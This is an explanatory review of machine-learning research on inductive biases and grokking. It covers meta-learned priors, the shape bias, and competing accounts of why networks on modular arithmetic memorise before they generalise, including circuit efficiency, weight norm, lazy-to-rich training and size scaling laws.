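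They tested the network on 56 languages it had not practised on, with training sets of 1 to 10,000 strings. It learned from nearly as few examples as a Bayesian program that searches explicitly for rules. A second network had the same architecture and learned each test language in the same way, but started from ordinary random weights. It needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian program to reach the same performance, so the starting weights account for the difference between the two networks. The first network took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian program took between a minute and a week.

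The advantage was much smaller on English. McCoy and Griffiths trained both networks on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children, then measured perplexity, which is lower when a network predicts the next word better. The network with the transferred prior scored 19.67 and the standard one 19.75. The difference was larger when data were scarce, as the Bayesian illustration would lead one to expect, since the prior matters most after the first few examples. With 1/32 of the text and a much smaller network, the scores were 51.2 with the prior and 57.4 without it. It also helps that repetition, one of the building blocks, has a counterpart in English. The network with the prior was usually better at sentences with several nested phrases, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen".

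The tenfold saving came only after practice on 25,000 languages, which supplied about 2.6 million strings for training the copies and another 25 million for testing them. That practice is worthwhile for a learner that will face many related languages, but a learner that needs only one would do better to start from random weights. McCoy and Griffiths also trained a network on all 25,000 languages together, without the cycle of copying and testing, and it performed substantially worse.

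Other biases take far less practice. Psychologists have taught 17-month-olds the shape bias, a preference for using shape to work out what a name refers to. Over seven weekly play sessions, the toddlers learned four made-up names, each for objects with the same shape but different colours and materials. Afterwards, unlike toddlers who had not had the sessions, they also extended new names to other objects of the same shape. Feinman and Lake (2018) gave small neural networks similar training in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*.

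Feinman and Lake's simplest network received lists of ones and zeros that stood for an object's shape, colour and texture. Before training, when given a new object and three possible matches, it rated the match with the same shape as most similar 35 per cent of the time, which is about chance. After training on three examples from each of four categories, the figure rose to 80 per cent, even though all the shapes, colours and textures in the test were new. A network that worked from images was harder to train, but it reached 75 per cent with six examples from each of eight categories. An earlier network, trained on roughly 1,000 categories with 1,200 photographs each, had shown a weaker shape bias of 68 per cent on a similar test.

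Networks can therefore acquire a useful bias from a few dozen distinct examples or fewer, if the examples isolate the relevant feature. In this training set, shape always determined the name, while colour and texture varied at random. When colour determined the name instead, the networks learned a colour bias. Feinman and Lake repeated the examples many times, training the simple network for 200 epochs and the image network for 400. The toddlers came close to the same standard with only two examples from each of four categories, although they also had more than a year of experience outside the play sessions.

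### Suitable biases and grokking

The same approach works on modular arithmetic. For addition modulo 67, Pearce and colleagues trained a network in which each number was represented by the horizontal and vertical coordinates of its position on a clock face, and they kept those coordinates fixed during training. The network learned to add with perfect accuracy using five units and 20 adjustable weights. The network they had trained without these built-in coordinates used 24 units and 3,216 weights.

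The fixed circle gives the network much of what an adult knows when they recognise a clock, including the order of the numbers and that they wrap round. The result shows how much of the original task is finding a good way to represent the numbers. It concerns how small a network can be and still learn the rule, so it does not directly measure the generalisation delay.

How a network's weights are represented can also determine whether it generalises. Pearce and colleagues found that their network failed to generalise on modular arithmetic, even with weight decay, when each of its two layers of weights was a single matrix. It succeeded when they replaced at least one matrix with the product of two. The change affects which solution training tends to reach without letting the network compute anything new, so it is a pure example of inductive bias.

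In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) measured the delay between memorisation and generalisation. They trained a network on 40 per cent of the 2,211 distinct sums modulo 67 until it generalised. They then removed the smallest 60 per cent of its weights, reset the rest to their original random values and retrained the network on the same examples. This time, test accuracy rose almost together with training accuracy, so the delay nearly disappeared. The retrained network had inherited only the pattern of surviving connections and their original starting weights.

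A thinned-out network also has fewer weights and a smaller weight norm, either of which might explain the improvement. To test the effect of the norm, Minegishi and colleagues scaled down the starting weights of a full network until their norm matched, but that network generalised much later. To test the effect of having fewer connections, they removed the same share of weights before training by four other methods, and the resulting networks did worse than the original full network. They conclude that the improvement comes from the particular pattern of connections. Patterns taken from the network before about epoch 25,000, when it had not yet fully generalised, did not let a new network generalise fully either.

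Direct evidence suggests that "a good pattern of connections" is more than a name for whatever the other two explanations leave out. After 2,000 epochs, the weights in the thinned-out network already formed regular waves, a sign of the circuit that networks use for modular addition, while those in the full network still looked random.

In another experiment, Minegishi and colleagues started from a network that had memorised its training set and removed connections without changing the remaining weights. Test accuracy rose to an average of 92 per cent over 2,000 epochs of searching for which connections to remove. Ordinary training with weight decay eventually reached 100 per cent, but combining the two methods gave the fastest early progress. After 600 epochs, the combination had reached 82 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for weight decay alone.

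The inherited pattern is not a practical way to avoid the delay, because Minegishi and colleagues could obtain it only from a network that had already gone through the delay. As in the experiment with the fixed circle, the network that inherits the pattern starts with part of the answer. This makes the experiments relevant to people, who also start with earlier learning that a count of the new examples leaves out.

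### What changes after pre-training

Most experiments on grokking use networks with random starting weights, whereas the networks people use every day have already been trained extensively. Griffiths and colleagues argue that pre-trained networks can have entirely different inductive biases from untrained ones. Networks trained from scratch often rely on superficial cues and fail to recombine what they have learned, but large language models can learn simple logical concepts and solve analogies from a few examples in their instructions. Earlier training may also help explain why Huber and colleagues' networks, which had already trained on ImageNet, kept pace with people on 36 new images.

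Griffiths and colleagues connect this change to meta-learning, which they divide into two forms. In the first, which McCoy and Griffiths used, training produces good starting weights, which the network then adjusts to learn a new task. In the second, the weights stay fixed and the network adapts its behaviour to the examples it is given, as a language model does within a conversation.

Griffiths and colleagues accept that the inductive biases of current AI systems still differ from those of people, and cite the enormous amount of text that language models need as evidence. They also point out that the networks with the most human-like abilities have trained on language, computer code and mathematics, which already have the structure the networks are supposed to discover. Children encounter language and mathematics too, but in much smaller amounts. It is still unclear whether a network could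 develop the same biases from a child's experience.

### Did evolution do the pre-training?

If evolution counts as a long training run, it is unfair to compare a baby, who starts with the results, with a network that starts from random weights. Patel replies in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the results would not fit into the human genome, which he puts at 3 gigabytes, while the most advanced models take up terabytes. His figure for the genome is too high. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each takes 2 bits to record because it is one of four possibilities, so the total is about 750 megabytes. It would take up 3 gigabytes as a text file that used a whole byte for each letter.

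The correction strengthens Patel's argument. He estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. Even if the whole genome described only synapses, it would have just one bit for every 17,000 of them. Evolution therefore can't have passed down a full set of trained connection strengths the way a company can copy a trained model. Most of an adult's detailed knowledge must come from experience.

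But a small genome can still specify a powerful way of learning. Patel himself suggests that evolution may have found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, which determine what the brain tries to get better at. The genome can also specify general rules about which types of cell connect to which, but it could not list individual connections, as the pattern in the experiment by Minegishi and colleagues does.

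McCoy and Griffiths show that a useful bias can be described very compactly. All 25,000 of their practice languages came from a single 21-kilobyte file, and the human genome has room for more than 35,000 files of that size. Their network still needed millions of strings to learn the bias that the file describes, whereas a brain might acquire such a bias as it grows, through early experience, or both. Babies seem disposed to track objects and look for causes, while the toddlers in the shape experiment acquired their bias in seven weeks of play. The genome is too small to hold as much knowledge as a trained language model, but we can infer very little from its size about how much of people's speed comes from an inherited ability to learn.

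## Why does a network fit its examples long before it finds the rule?

An untrained network lacks the knowledge that lets an adult recognise a clock, but with enough training it can learn a method that works something like one. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a network that had grokked modular addition calculates its answers. They then went back through the training run and found that this method had been forming for thousands of epochs while the test results barely changed.

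### How the network adds

The network was a single-layer Transformer trained to do addition modulo 113. It trained with weight decay on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830 sums. Each epoch was one step on the whole training set. The network soon got every training example right, but took about 10,000 epochs to generalise.

The finished network turns each number into an angle, like the position of a hand on a clock. The angle for a number a is wa, where

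w = 2πk / 113

and k, the frequency, is a whole number that sets how many of the 113 positions the hand moves each time a goes up by one. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and adds two angles using these identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

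The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

Adding 11 and 2 on a twelve-hour clock, where each hour is 30 degrees, illustrates the calculation. 11 is 330 degrees, with a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of −0.5, and 2 is 60 degrees, with a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87. The identities give the sum a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5, which correspond to 30 degrees, or one o'clock. The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

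With 113 positions and k = 1, the right answer would score less than 0.002 higher than its neighbours. The network widens this gap by adding the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each frequency puts the numbers around the circle in a different order, so a wrong answer close to the right one at one frequency is usually far from it at another. If all five frequencies had equal weight, the right answer would score 5, its neighbours about −2 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

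Nanda and colleagues checked that the network depends on these waves. Of its 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a simple formula with a single frequency, and replacing their outputs with that formula raised the loss by only 3 per cent. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's outputs made the loss much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70 per cent.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how unreliable units can produce a reliable answer. In the paper's two-layer networks, each unit settles on one frequency and gives a noisy signal. Units with the same frequency spread out evenly around the circle, so their errors cancel, much as in a majority vote. The paper also proves, for a simplified version of the network, that frequencies compete within each unit and that the one with the best combination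 of initial strength and alignment wins. The random starting weights therefore help determine which version of the circuit emerges. Most of these experiments used the complete table for training, so they show more about how the circuit forms than about why it forms late.

### Progress that test accuracy doesn't show

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues used two measures to look for the circuit in earlier versions of the network. The restricted loss is the loss when only the waves at those frequencies remain in the outputs, so it falls as the circuit improves. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those waves are removed. It rises when the network starts to rely on the circuit for examples it had memorised.

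| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

Training loss is also flat during circuit formation, so ordinary learning curves show no progress for 8,000 epochs. In that time, the network gradually switches from memorised answers to the circuit on the examples it has already fitted. The sum of the squared weights falls throughout this phase and drops more sharply during clean-up, when weight decay removes the rest of the memorised solution. The sudden jump in test accuracy therefore comes at the end of a gradual change. The measures can be calculated only afterwards, because they rely on the frequencies of the finished circuit, and Nanda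 and colleagues could not use them to predict when the jump would happen.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, showed that hidden progress does not require a training loss close to zero. They trained 20 small networks on addition modulo 31 and chose in advance to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000. During that period, every network got all its training examples right and its training loss varied by less than 8 per cent, yet test accuracy rose from zero to above 90 per cent.

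At intervals, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also fitted a new output layer to the network's hidden units, using only the training examples. They used this layer only for measurement and never put it into the network. It reached 90 per cent test accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did. The hidden units therefore contained enough information for generalisation long before the network made full use of it. Ordinary training may behave differently, because they used unusual updates of fixed length, which can keep the weights moving however small the gradient becomes, and started the first layer with large weights.

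### Circuit efficiency

The three phases describe how the circuit replaces the memorised answers, but they don't explain why weight decay favours the circuit. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that the circuit produces the same outputs with smaller weights.

Their argument starts from the fact that training doesn't stop once all the answers are right. The network turns its raw scores into probabilities, and the usual loss is −log of the probability it gives the right answer. With 113 possible answers, a score 5 points higher than every alternative gives the right answer a probability of 57 per cent and a loss of 0.56. A 10-point lead gives 99.5 per cent and a loss of 0.005. Gradient descent therefore keeps increasing the scores of correct answers, which usually requires larger weights. Weight decay pulls the other way. We can write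 the two pressures as one total to minimise:

total loss = prediction loss + (λ/2) × (weight norm)²

where λ is again the strength of the decay. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores from a small weight norm. At a given total cost, an efficient circuit can afford to be stronger.

Grokking then follows from three conditions:

- The network can fit its training set either with a memorising circuit, which fails on new examples, or with a generalising circuit, which gets them right.
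- The generalising circuit is more efficient.
- The generalising circuit is slower to learn.

The memorising circuit develops first and fits the training set. As the generalising circuit becomes available, training can reduce the total loss further by strengthening it and letting the memorising circuit shrink.

Varma and colleagues tested this logic in a simulation with two ready-made lookup tables, one correct everywhere and one correct only on the training examples. Gradient descent could change only how strongly each table contributed to the answer. Each strength was the product of two adjustable numbers. The gradient for either number is proportional to the other, so a table that starts with a tiny number gains strength slowly. With all three conditions in place, test loss fell late, as in grokking. When the generalising table was less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both tables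 could gain strength equally quickly, it fell without delay.

The rule's greater efficiency was an assumption in the simulation, but Varma and colleagues also explain why it should hold. Suppose one more example is added to a training set that a network has already fitted. If the network has learned the rule, it already gives the right answer and its weights don't need to change. If it has memorised the other examples, it has to store the new one too, which takes extra weight norm. The norm needed for memorising therefore grows with the training set, while the norm needed for the rule stays the same. Memorising can take less norm than the rule when there are very few examples, but it takes more once the dataset passes some critical size.

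To measure separately how much weight norm memorising and generalising require, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised, and others on enough correct examples that nearly all of their output came from the trigonometric circuit. To produce scores of a given size, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm as the training set grew, but the generalising networks did not. Results varied a lot between random seeds, and the memorising networks with the smallest norms needed less than some of the generalising ones. The theory also correctly predicted that a network can stop generalising if it continues training on too few examples.

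Results from Nanda and colleagues fit the same pattern. Networks trained on 30 per cent of the addition table generalised immediately modulo 401, where that share is about 48,000 sums. Modulo 53, where it is about 840, they never generalised under the usual weight decay but did when the decay was five times as strong. This seems to conflict with the argument by Varma and colleagues that the critical dataset size doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay, though the networks with weaker decay may only have needed longer training.

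Efficiency explains why the network ends up with the rule, but not why the rule takes so long to learn. Varma and colleagues list that as an open question.

### Slow formation of structured representations

One possible reason the network finds the rule late is that it first has to learn a useful way to represent the numbers. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) studies a simplified network that gives each number a set of adjustable coordinates, called an embedding. The network adds the embeddings of the two input numbers and passes the sum to a decoder, which turns it into an answer.

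Suppose the network has learned that 6 + 8 = 14, and the embeddings of 5 and 9 add up to the same vector as those of 6 and 8. The decoder then receives the same input for both sums, so it gives the right answer for 5 + 9 even if 5 + 9 was never in the training set. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues call such a set of four numbers a parallelogram, after the shape their embeddings form. In their experiments, the number of parallelograms closely predicted how well a network generalised.

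Training can also create parallelograms. If both 6 + 8 and 5 + 9 are in the training set, and the decoder never gives the same answer to two different totals, the network can fit both examples only if their totals match. With enough such pairs, the points must form an evenly spaced row in ordinary addition. In modular addition, they form a circle.

To estimate how long this takes, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues left out the decoder and modelled the embeddings as if gradient descent directly reduced the average mismatch between totals that should be equal:

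mismatch = average of |E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|² / Σ|E_k|²

Here E_k is the embedding of the number k, and the average covers pairs of training examples with the same answer, i + j = m + n. In this model, the last irregularities shrink in proportion to e^(−rt), where t is time and the rate r depends on which sums are in the training set. The time to generalise is therefore roughly proportional to 1/r. If the training set has too few sums to determine the arrangement, r is zero and the row never forms. Real networks followed the predicted trend but didn't match the exact numbers.

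The delay depends on how fast the embeddings learn relative to the decoder. A decoder that learns quickly can memorise the right answer for each total before the numbers' embeddings have moved into a useful arrangement. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues varied the two learning rates and found that networks generalised promptly when the embeddings learned somewhat faster than the decoder, but only memorised when the decoder was fast and the embeddings were slow. Grokking occurred at settings between these two, so they regard it as a result of badly chosen settings.

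They also examined a Transformer learning addition modulo 53. After 1,000 steps, it got all the training examples right but only 10 per cent of the test examples, and its embeddings showed no visible order. By step 20,000, the embeddings formed a circle and test accuracy was 100 per cent. This fits the theory, but the timing alone does not prove that the circle caused the improvement.

### Large initial weights

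In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark trace the delay to the size of the weights. They trained networks with the weight norm held fixed at different values, then plotted the loss against the norm. The training loss was L-shaped, high for small norms and close to zero for all larger ones. The test loss was U-shaped, lowest near one particular norm.

If a network starts well above that norm, it quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training set but doesn't generalise. The gradient there is close to zero, so the weights change mainly because weight decay slowly shrinks them. If w₀ is the starting norm and w_c is the norm at which test loss is lowest, the time to shrink from one to the other is about

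t ≈ ln(w₀ / w_c) / λ

A network that starts at twice the best norm needs 0.69/λ units of time to reach it, and one that starts at ten times the best norm needs 2.3/λ. Halving the weight decay λ therefore doubles the delay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark found this relationship in a small network that learned to imitate another network. The strength of the decay did not affect how long the network took to fit its training set.

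Networks grok on modular arithmetic even when their starting weights are of ordinary size. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark suggest that this is because the best weight norm depends on how well the network represents the numbers. If the embeddings are randomly arranged, the decoder may have to distinguish on the order of p² pairs, or about 12,800 for p = 113. If they are well arranged, it has to distinguish only on the order of p totals, which takes smaller weights. On this account, an ordinary starting norm is too large for the solution the network eventually finds. Keeping the norm small throughout training nearly eliminated grokking in their experiment on a modular arithmetic task.

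Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, give a strong reason why the weight norm alone can't determine whether a network generalises. In many common networks, multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies all the scores by another positive number and leaves their order unchanged, so any set of answers the network can give at one norm is also possible at every other. The norm's effect must therefore come from how it influences training. One of the *Omnigrok* experiments also doesn't fit the simple version of the theory, because a network learning a property of molecules generalised late without weight decay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark take this as a sign that training has some other, implicit form of regularisation.

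### From fixed features to learned features

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain how the size of the weights can influence training. A network's features are the quantities its hidden units compute from the input, and they are random at first. If training barely changes the weights w from their starting values w₀, the output f for an input x is approximately

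f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

This model is linear in the changes to the weights, and the gradient ∇f(w₀, x) supplies a fixed set of features. Researchers call training lazy when the features stay fixed and rich when they adapt to the task. A lazy network can fit its training examples by finding a combination of its random features, but that combination may be useless on new examples. On this account, grokking happens when training starts lazy and becomes rich only after the network has fitted its training set.

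Large starting weights make lazy training more likely because a small relative change in them can alter the outputs a great deal. Multiplying the network's output by a large number α has the same effect. In both cases, the network can fit the training set while its features stay almost the same.

Kumar and colleagues analyse a task in which the correct output is the square of a weighted sum of D inputs. A network needs on the order of D² examples to generalise if its features are fixed, but on the order of D if it learns them. For D = 100, that is roughly 10,000 examples compared with 100. A network trained on 1,000 examples can therefore generalise only if its features change, and if they change late, it generalises long after it has fitted its examples. With far more data, there would be no delay because the network could generalise even with fixed features.

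They also found a delay in a two-layer network learning addition modulo 23 with ordinary gradient descent and no weight decay. The network's weight norm rose during training. They then changed only α in the Transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Larger values lengthened the delay, and a small enough value eliminated it. Changing α also eliminated grokking on handwritten digits without altering the starting weight norm.

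Lyu and colleagues proved that the switch from lazy to rich training can be sharp. Their proof covers idealised networks with weight decay and starting weights s times as large as a reference set, where s is very large. At first, weight decay shrinks the weights to about s·e^(−λt) times their reference values while barely changing their relative sizes. As long as that factor is large, tiny adjustments are enough to fit the training set. It falls to about 1 at

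t ≈ (log s) / λ

and from then on the network can only keep fitting the examples by changing its features. This is essentially the formula from *Omnigrok*, but the explanation no longer depends on a special weight norm at which networks generalise.

In their experiment on addition modulo 97, the network fitted its training set within a million steps but generalised only after about ten million. With a learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay of 0.0001, the theory's basic unit of time, 1/λ, corresponds to five million steps. Larger starting weights or weaker decay delayed generalisation further.

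### Where the accounts disagree

| Account | What takes so long | Must the weight norm fall? | What removes the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit efficiency | The generalising circuit grows slowly | Normally, as the cheaper circuit takes over | Learning the rule as quickly as the memorised answers |
| Structured representations | The numbers must move into a useful arrangement | No specific prediction | Faster embeddings relative to the decoder |
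| Large initial weights | The weights must shrink to a suitable size | Yes | Smaller starting weights |
| Learned features | The initial features must change | No | Smaller starting weights or a smaller output scale |

The accounts differ most clearly on weight norm. The experiment in which the norm rose without weight decay shows that neither a falling norm nor weight decay is necessary for delayed generalisation. That experiment was small, with only 529 possible sums, 90 per cent of them in the training set. But the run by Power and colleagues also had no weight decay, and its delay remains one of the longest on record.

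Other networks seem to need some form of regularisation. Without it, the Transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied did not generalise, and its excluded loss never rose, so the circuit apparently never formed. Without weight decay, Lyu and colleagues' networks eventually generalised perfectly, but gradually. The experiments used different networks and training methods, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent also favours efficient circuits, but more weakly than weight decay does.

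*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that weight norm is widely observed to correlate with grokking, but that the norm's causal role is unclear. The experiments with α suggest that the norm is probably one way of controlling how fast features change rather than the underlying cause of grokking.

Two papers add theoretical support for the move from lazy to rich training. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives a fast phase, in which the network approaches the fixed-feature solution, and a slower one that leads to the learned-feature solution. In this account, weight decay can trigger or speed up the change. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying simple layered models first, describes grokking as the result of a poor starting point in the lazy regime. A network that starts in the rich regime need not go through the delay.

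Kumar and colleagues cannot say exactly how many examples or how much training a network needs before it generalises, and they say the role of more complex training methods is poorly understood. Changing features may not be the only route to grokking, since Kumar and Sankaranarayanan cite work on late generalisation with fixed features.

For modular addition, the accounts are largely compatible. Lazy training explains how a network can fit its examples before it has useful features, and the work on embeddings describes what those features look like. Circuit efficiency explains why weight decay then favours the rule, and why this depends on the number of examples. A 2026 account by He and colleagues combines several of these ideas. In it, memorisation is followed by two stages of generalisation. Weight decay removes the leftover noise and refines the waves until only the frequencies the network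 needs remain.

### Fitting the examples is not the same as learning the rule

A lookup table and a circuit for addition can have the same training loss, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Gradient descent makes small changes to the current weights rather than choosing between finished solutions. Memorising can reduce the loss straight away using random features, while the addition circuit is much less useful until its embeddings, hidden units and output layer work together.

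Once the network has fitted its examples, the prediction loss does little to move it from one correct method to another. The pressure towards the rule is indirect and comes from weight decay or from the way gradient descent continues to change the features. That pressure doesn't always improve generalisation. Lyu and colleagues constructed a task on which a network first got both its training and test examples right, but its test accuracy suddenly collapsed with further training. They call this "misgrokking".

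## Does a larger model generalise sooner?

A larger network can memorise more answers, but it also starts with more random features from which a circuit for the rule can develop. On modular arithmetic, a larger network usually generalises in fewer steps, although estimates of the reduction range from large to barely noticeable. Memorisation often speeds up even more, so a delay between memorisation and generalisation can appear as networks grow.

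### Early ideas about circuits and size

Pope (2022) gave an early explanation of grokking in *Hypothesis*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, which hosts discussion of AI safety research. Pope argued that gradient descent favours general circuits, meaning those that give the right answer on many training examples. Suppose a network stores two examples in two separate circuits. Training strengthens each circuit only when its own example comes up, and updates for other examples tend to damage it. A single circuit that handles both examples is strengthened twice as often. Pope therefore expected small circuits to merge into larger ones until one circuit covered the whole task.

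In the replies, Rohin Shah, who later worked with Varma on the theory of circuit efficiency, agreed that gradual merging probably describes most networks. He doubted that it describes grokking, because modular arithmetic may have only two solutions, a memorised table and the true rule, with nothing useful in between. He thought this picture might also help explain why larger networks tend to do better.

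Shah also suggested that a network in the middle of grokking might tolerate a much higher learning rate, because its gradients are tiny once it has memorised the training set. Tom Lieberum tried this on modular addition, and a tenfold increase cut the final stage from about 1,700 steps to 150. But on modular division, even a fivefold increase mid-grokking destroyed the network's progress, although the same rate worked well from the start of training. In Pope's runs, a tenfold increase prevented generalisation, while a fiftyfold increase made it happen sooner. Shah concluded that his prediction had failed. These experiments varied only the learning rate, so they don't show whether a larger model generalises sooner.

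Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, trained two-layer Transformers of different widths on division modulo 97 and compared them after 400,000 steps. A network's width is the number of values it uses to represent each symbol. As width increased, test loss fell, rose steeply around the point where the networks began to fit their training set, and then fell again. Networks of intermediate width had only memorised the examples, while wider ones had also learned the rule.

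Because a single network goes through the same stages over time, Davies and colleagues proposed that extra size has much the same effect as extra training. In their account, a network learns several patterns at different speeds. It first learns quick, useful ones, such as the fact that zero divided by anything is zero, which gave their networks a brief early rise in test accuracy. It then memorises answers and learns the rule last, much as in the theory of circuit efficiency. A larger network gets further through this sequence in a given number of training steps.

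If that is right, larger networks should generalise sooner. The experiment supports this for the widths tested, but it was designed to show the stages and gives no formula for the time to generalise. It also used a weight decay of only 0.00001, whereas most later studies use values thousands of times higher.

### Enough room to memorise

Song and Ye trained two-layer Transformers with widths from 10 to 1,000, mostly on half of the division table for a given prime p. In their main experiments, they used ten primes from 97 to 139 and ran each combination of prime and size with ten random seeds, for up to 5,000 epochs.

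The small networks showed no delay between memorisation and generalisation. Even smaller ones did badly on both training and test examples, and larger ones showed a delay.

An obvious guess is that the delay begins once a network has enough capacity to memorise its training set. To test this, Song and Ye trained small networks on random questions with random answers, which contain no rule to learn. If there are V possible answers, recording one of them takes log₂ V bits. A network that gives the right answer a high probability reduces the number of bits still needed, so the amount it has memorised is

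bits memorised = Σ [log₂ V + log₂ (probability of the right answer)]

where the sum runs over all the examples. A network that gives every answer the same probability scores zero. One that is certain of every right answer scores log₂ V bits per example.

Song and Ye tried datasets of 1,000 to 9,300 random examples and recorded the most information each network stored. This maximum grew almost exactly in line with the number of weights, by about 0.785 bits per weight.

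For p = 113, the training set has 6,328 examples. The network chooses each answer from 115 symbols (113 numbers plus the division and equals signs), so a random answer contains 6.85 bits. Together, the answers contain about 43,300 bits, which matches the capacity of a network with roughly 55,000 weights.

For several primes, networks slightly below this matching size still got nearly all the training and test examples right, so they must have learned something more compact than a lookup table. Networks well above it often generalised without delay, so a network with room to memorise does not necessarily memorise first.

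One reason is that memorising can be very slow even when a network has capacity to spare. A network with about 114,000 weights has twice the capacity needed to memorise this many random answers, but in two runs with an extended limit, it took 10,416 and 11,724 epochs to do so.

### Two laws for two speeds

Song and Ye therefore compared speeds. They measured memorisation time on random answers with the same number of bits as the real training set, and time to generalise on the division task itself. Both times came close to simple formulas. Unlike the better-known scaling laws for language models, which predict loss, these predict how long training takes:

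T_mem = B e^(γf), where f = K / (C P)

T_gen = A pᵃ P^(−b)

P is the number of weights, K is the number of bits in the dataset and C is the capacity per weight, 0.785 bits. So f is the share of the network's capacity that the dataset would fill. The fitted constants are A = 8.02 × 10⁸, a = −0.452, b = 1.11, B = 2.94 and γ = 15.5, with both times in epochs.

Memorisation time rises exponentially as the dataset fills more of the network's capacity. Time to generalise falls slightly faster than in inverse proportion to the number of weights. For p = 113, the formulas give these values:

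| Weights | Share of capacity filled | Time to memorise random answers | Time to generalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 28% | 212 epochs | 124 epochs |
| 300,000 | 18% | 51 epochs | 79 epochs |
| 1,000,000 | 6% | 7 epochs | 21 epochs |

At 200,000 weights, generalising is faster than memorising, so the formulas imply no delay. Adding 100,000 weights cuts the time to generalise by about a third and the time to memorise by three-quarters. Memorisation then comes first and a delay appears, even though the larger network learns the rule sooner than the smaller one. The two times are equal at about 243,000 weights.

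The difference between the two times is 28 epochs at 300,000 weights and 14 epochs at a million. The larger network's delay is shorter in epochs but takes up a larger share of its training. These differences only roughly predict the delay, because a network learning division may fit its training set faster or slower than it memorises random answers.

If the work in each epoch is proportional to the number of weights, P, total computation before generalising scales as P^(−0.11). By these formulas, a larger network generalises in fewer epochs but needs almost as much computation.

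Earlier work on language models had already found that larger ones memorise faster. Song and Ye suggest that this happens because stored examples interfere with each other less in a larger network. Suppose that keeping one stored answer intact blocks changes in c of the P directions in which the weights can move. On average, an attempted update then keeps a fraction 1 − c/P of its strength, measured as squared length. After n stored examples, the fraction left is

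(1 − c/P)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nc/P)

If progress slows by the same factor, the time to memorise grows as e^(nc/P), which is exponential in the amount stored per weight, as in the fitted formula.

If c is one less than the number of possible symbols (c = 114 when p = 113), the argument gives γ ≈ 13. Song and Ye's fits gave 11.1 over the full range of their data and 15.5 over a narrower range. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because they made the comparison after seeing the result and never measured c. They have no comparable explanation for the size of b, so the formula for generalising only describes their data.

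### How well the laws predict a delay

Song and Ye define the onset of grokking as the smallest network for which all ten runs show a delay. Across their ten primes, the onsets followed almost the same order as the sizes at which the measured times crossed. The crossing point also predicted the onset better than capacity alone did. However, the crossing point and the onset are not fully independent, because Song and Ye derived both the time to generalise and the delay from the same test-accuracy curves.

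The crossing point predicts the ranking correctly but puts the onset too high, typically by about 48 per cent when calculated from the measured times and about 87 per cent when calculated from the formulas. For p = 113, the formulas imply no delay below 243,000 weights, but in the experiments, networks with 138,000 to 155,000 weights already lagged by at least two epochs in all ten runs.

These delays are very short. An epoch at p = 113 is only 13 steps, and a delay of one epoch is enough to count. Whether a network shows such a short delay can depend on how the experimenters measure accuracy. Song and Ye used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They measured training accuracy during the epoch, with dropout on, and test accuracy at the end, with dropout off.

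This understates training accuracy and makes memorisation look later than it is. When Song and Ye scored random answers at the end of the epoch without dropout, networks reached the threshold two to fourteen times sooner, and the narrowest networks gained the most. Some of the smaller networks that appear to generalise immediately may therefore have a short delay that went undetected.

The formulas are also less reliable for large networks. Song and Ye fitted them only to networks small enough for the dataset to fill at least 22 per cent of their capacity, which at p = 113 means up to about 250,000 weights, so the last two rows of the table are extrapolations. One network with 554,000 weights fitted its training set by epoch 55 and generalised by epoch 95, whereas the formula gives 40 epochs. Song and Ye also note that learning slows in very wide networks when the learning rate stays the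 same. Larger networks clearly generalise sooner within the fitted range, but beyond it the gains are smaller than the formula implies.

The formulas predict that above some threshold prime, a network of any size will generalise before it memorises. A larger prime means a larger training set, so a network must be larger before it memorises faster than it generalises. But a larger network also generalises faster, and in the formula memorising never takes less than about three epochs, however large the network is. Song and Ye calculated the threshold prime as p ≈ 168, with a 95 per cent interval from 149 to 193.

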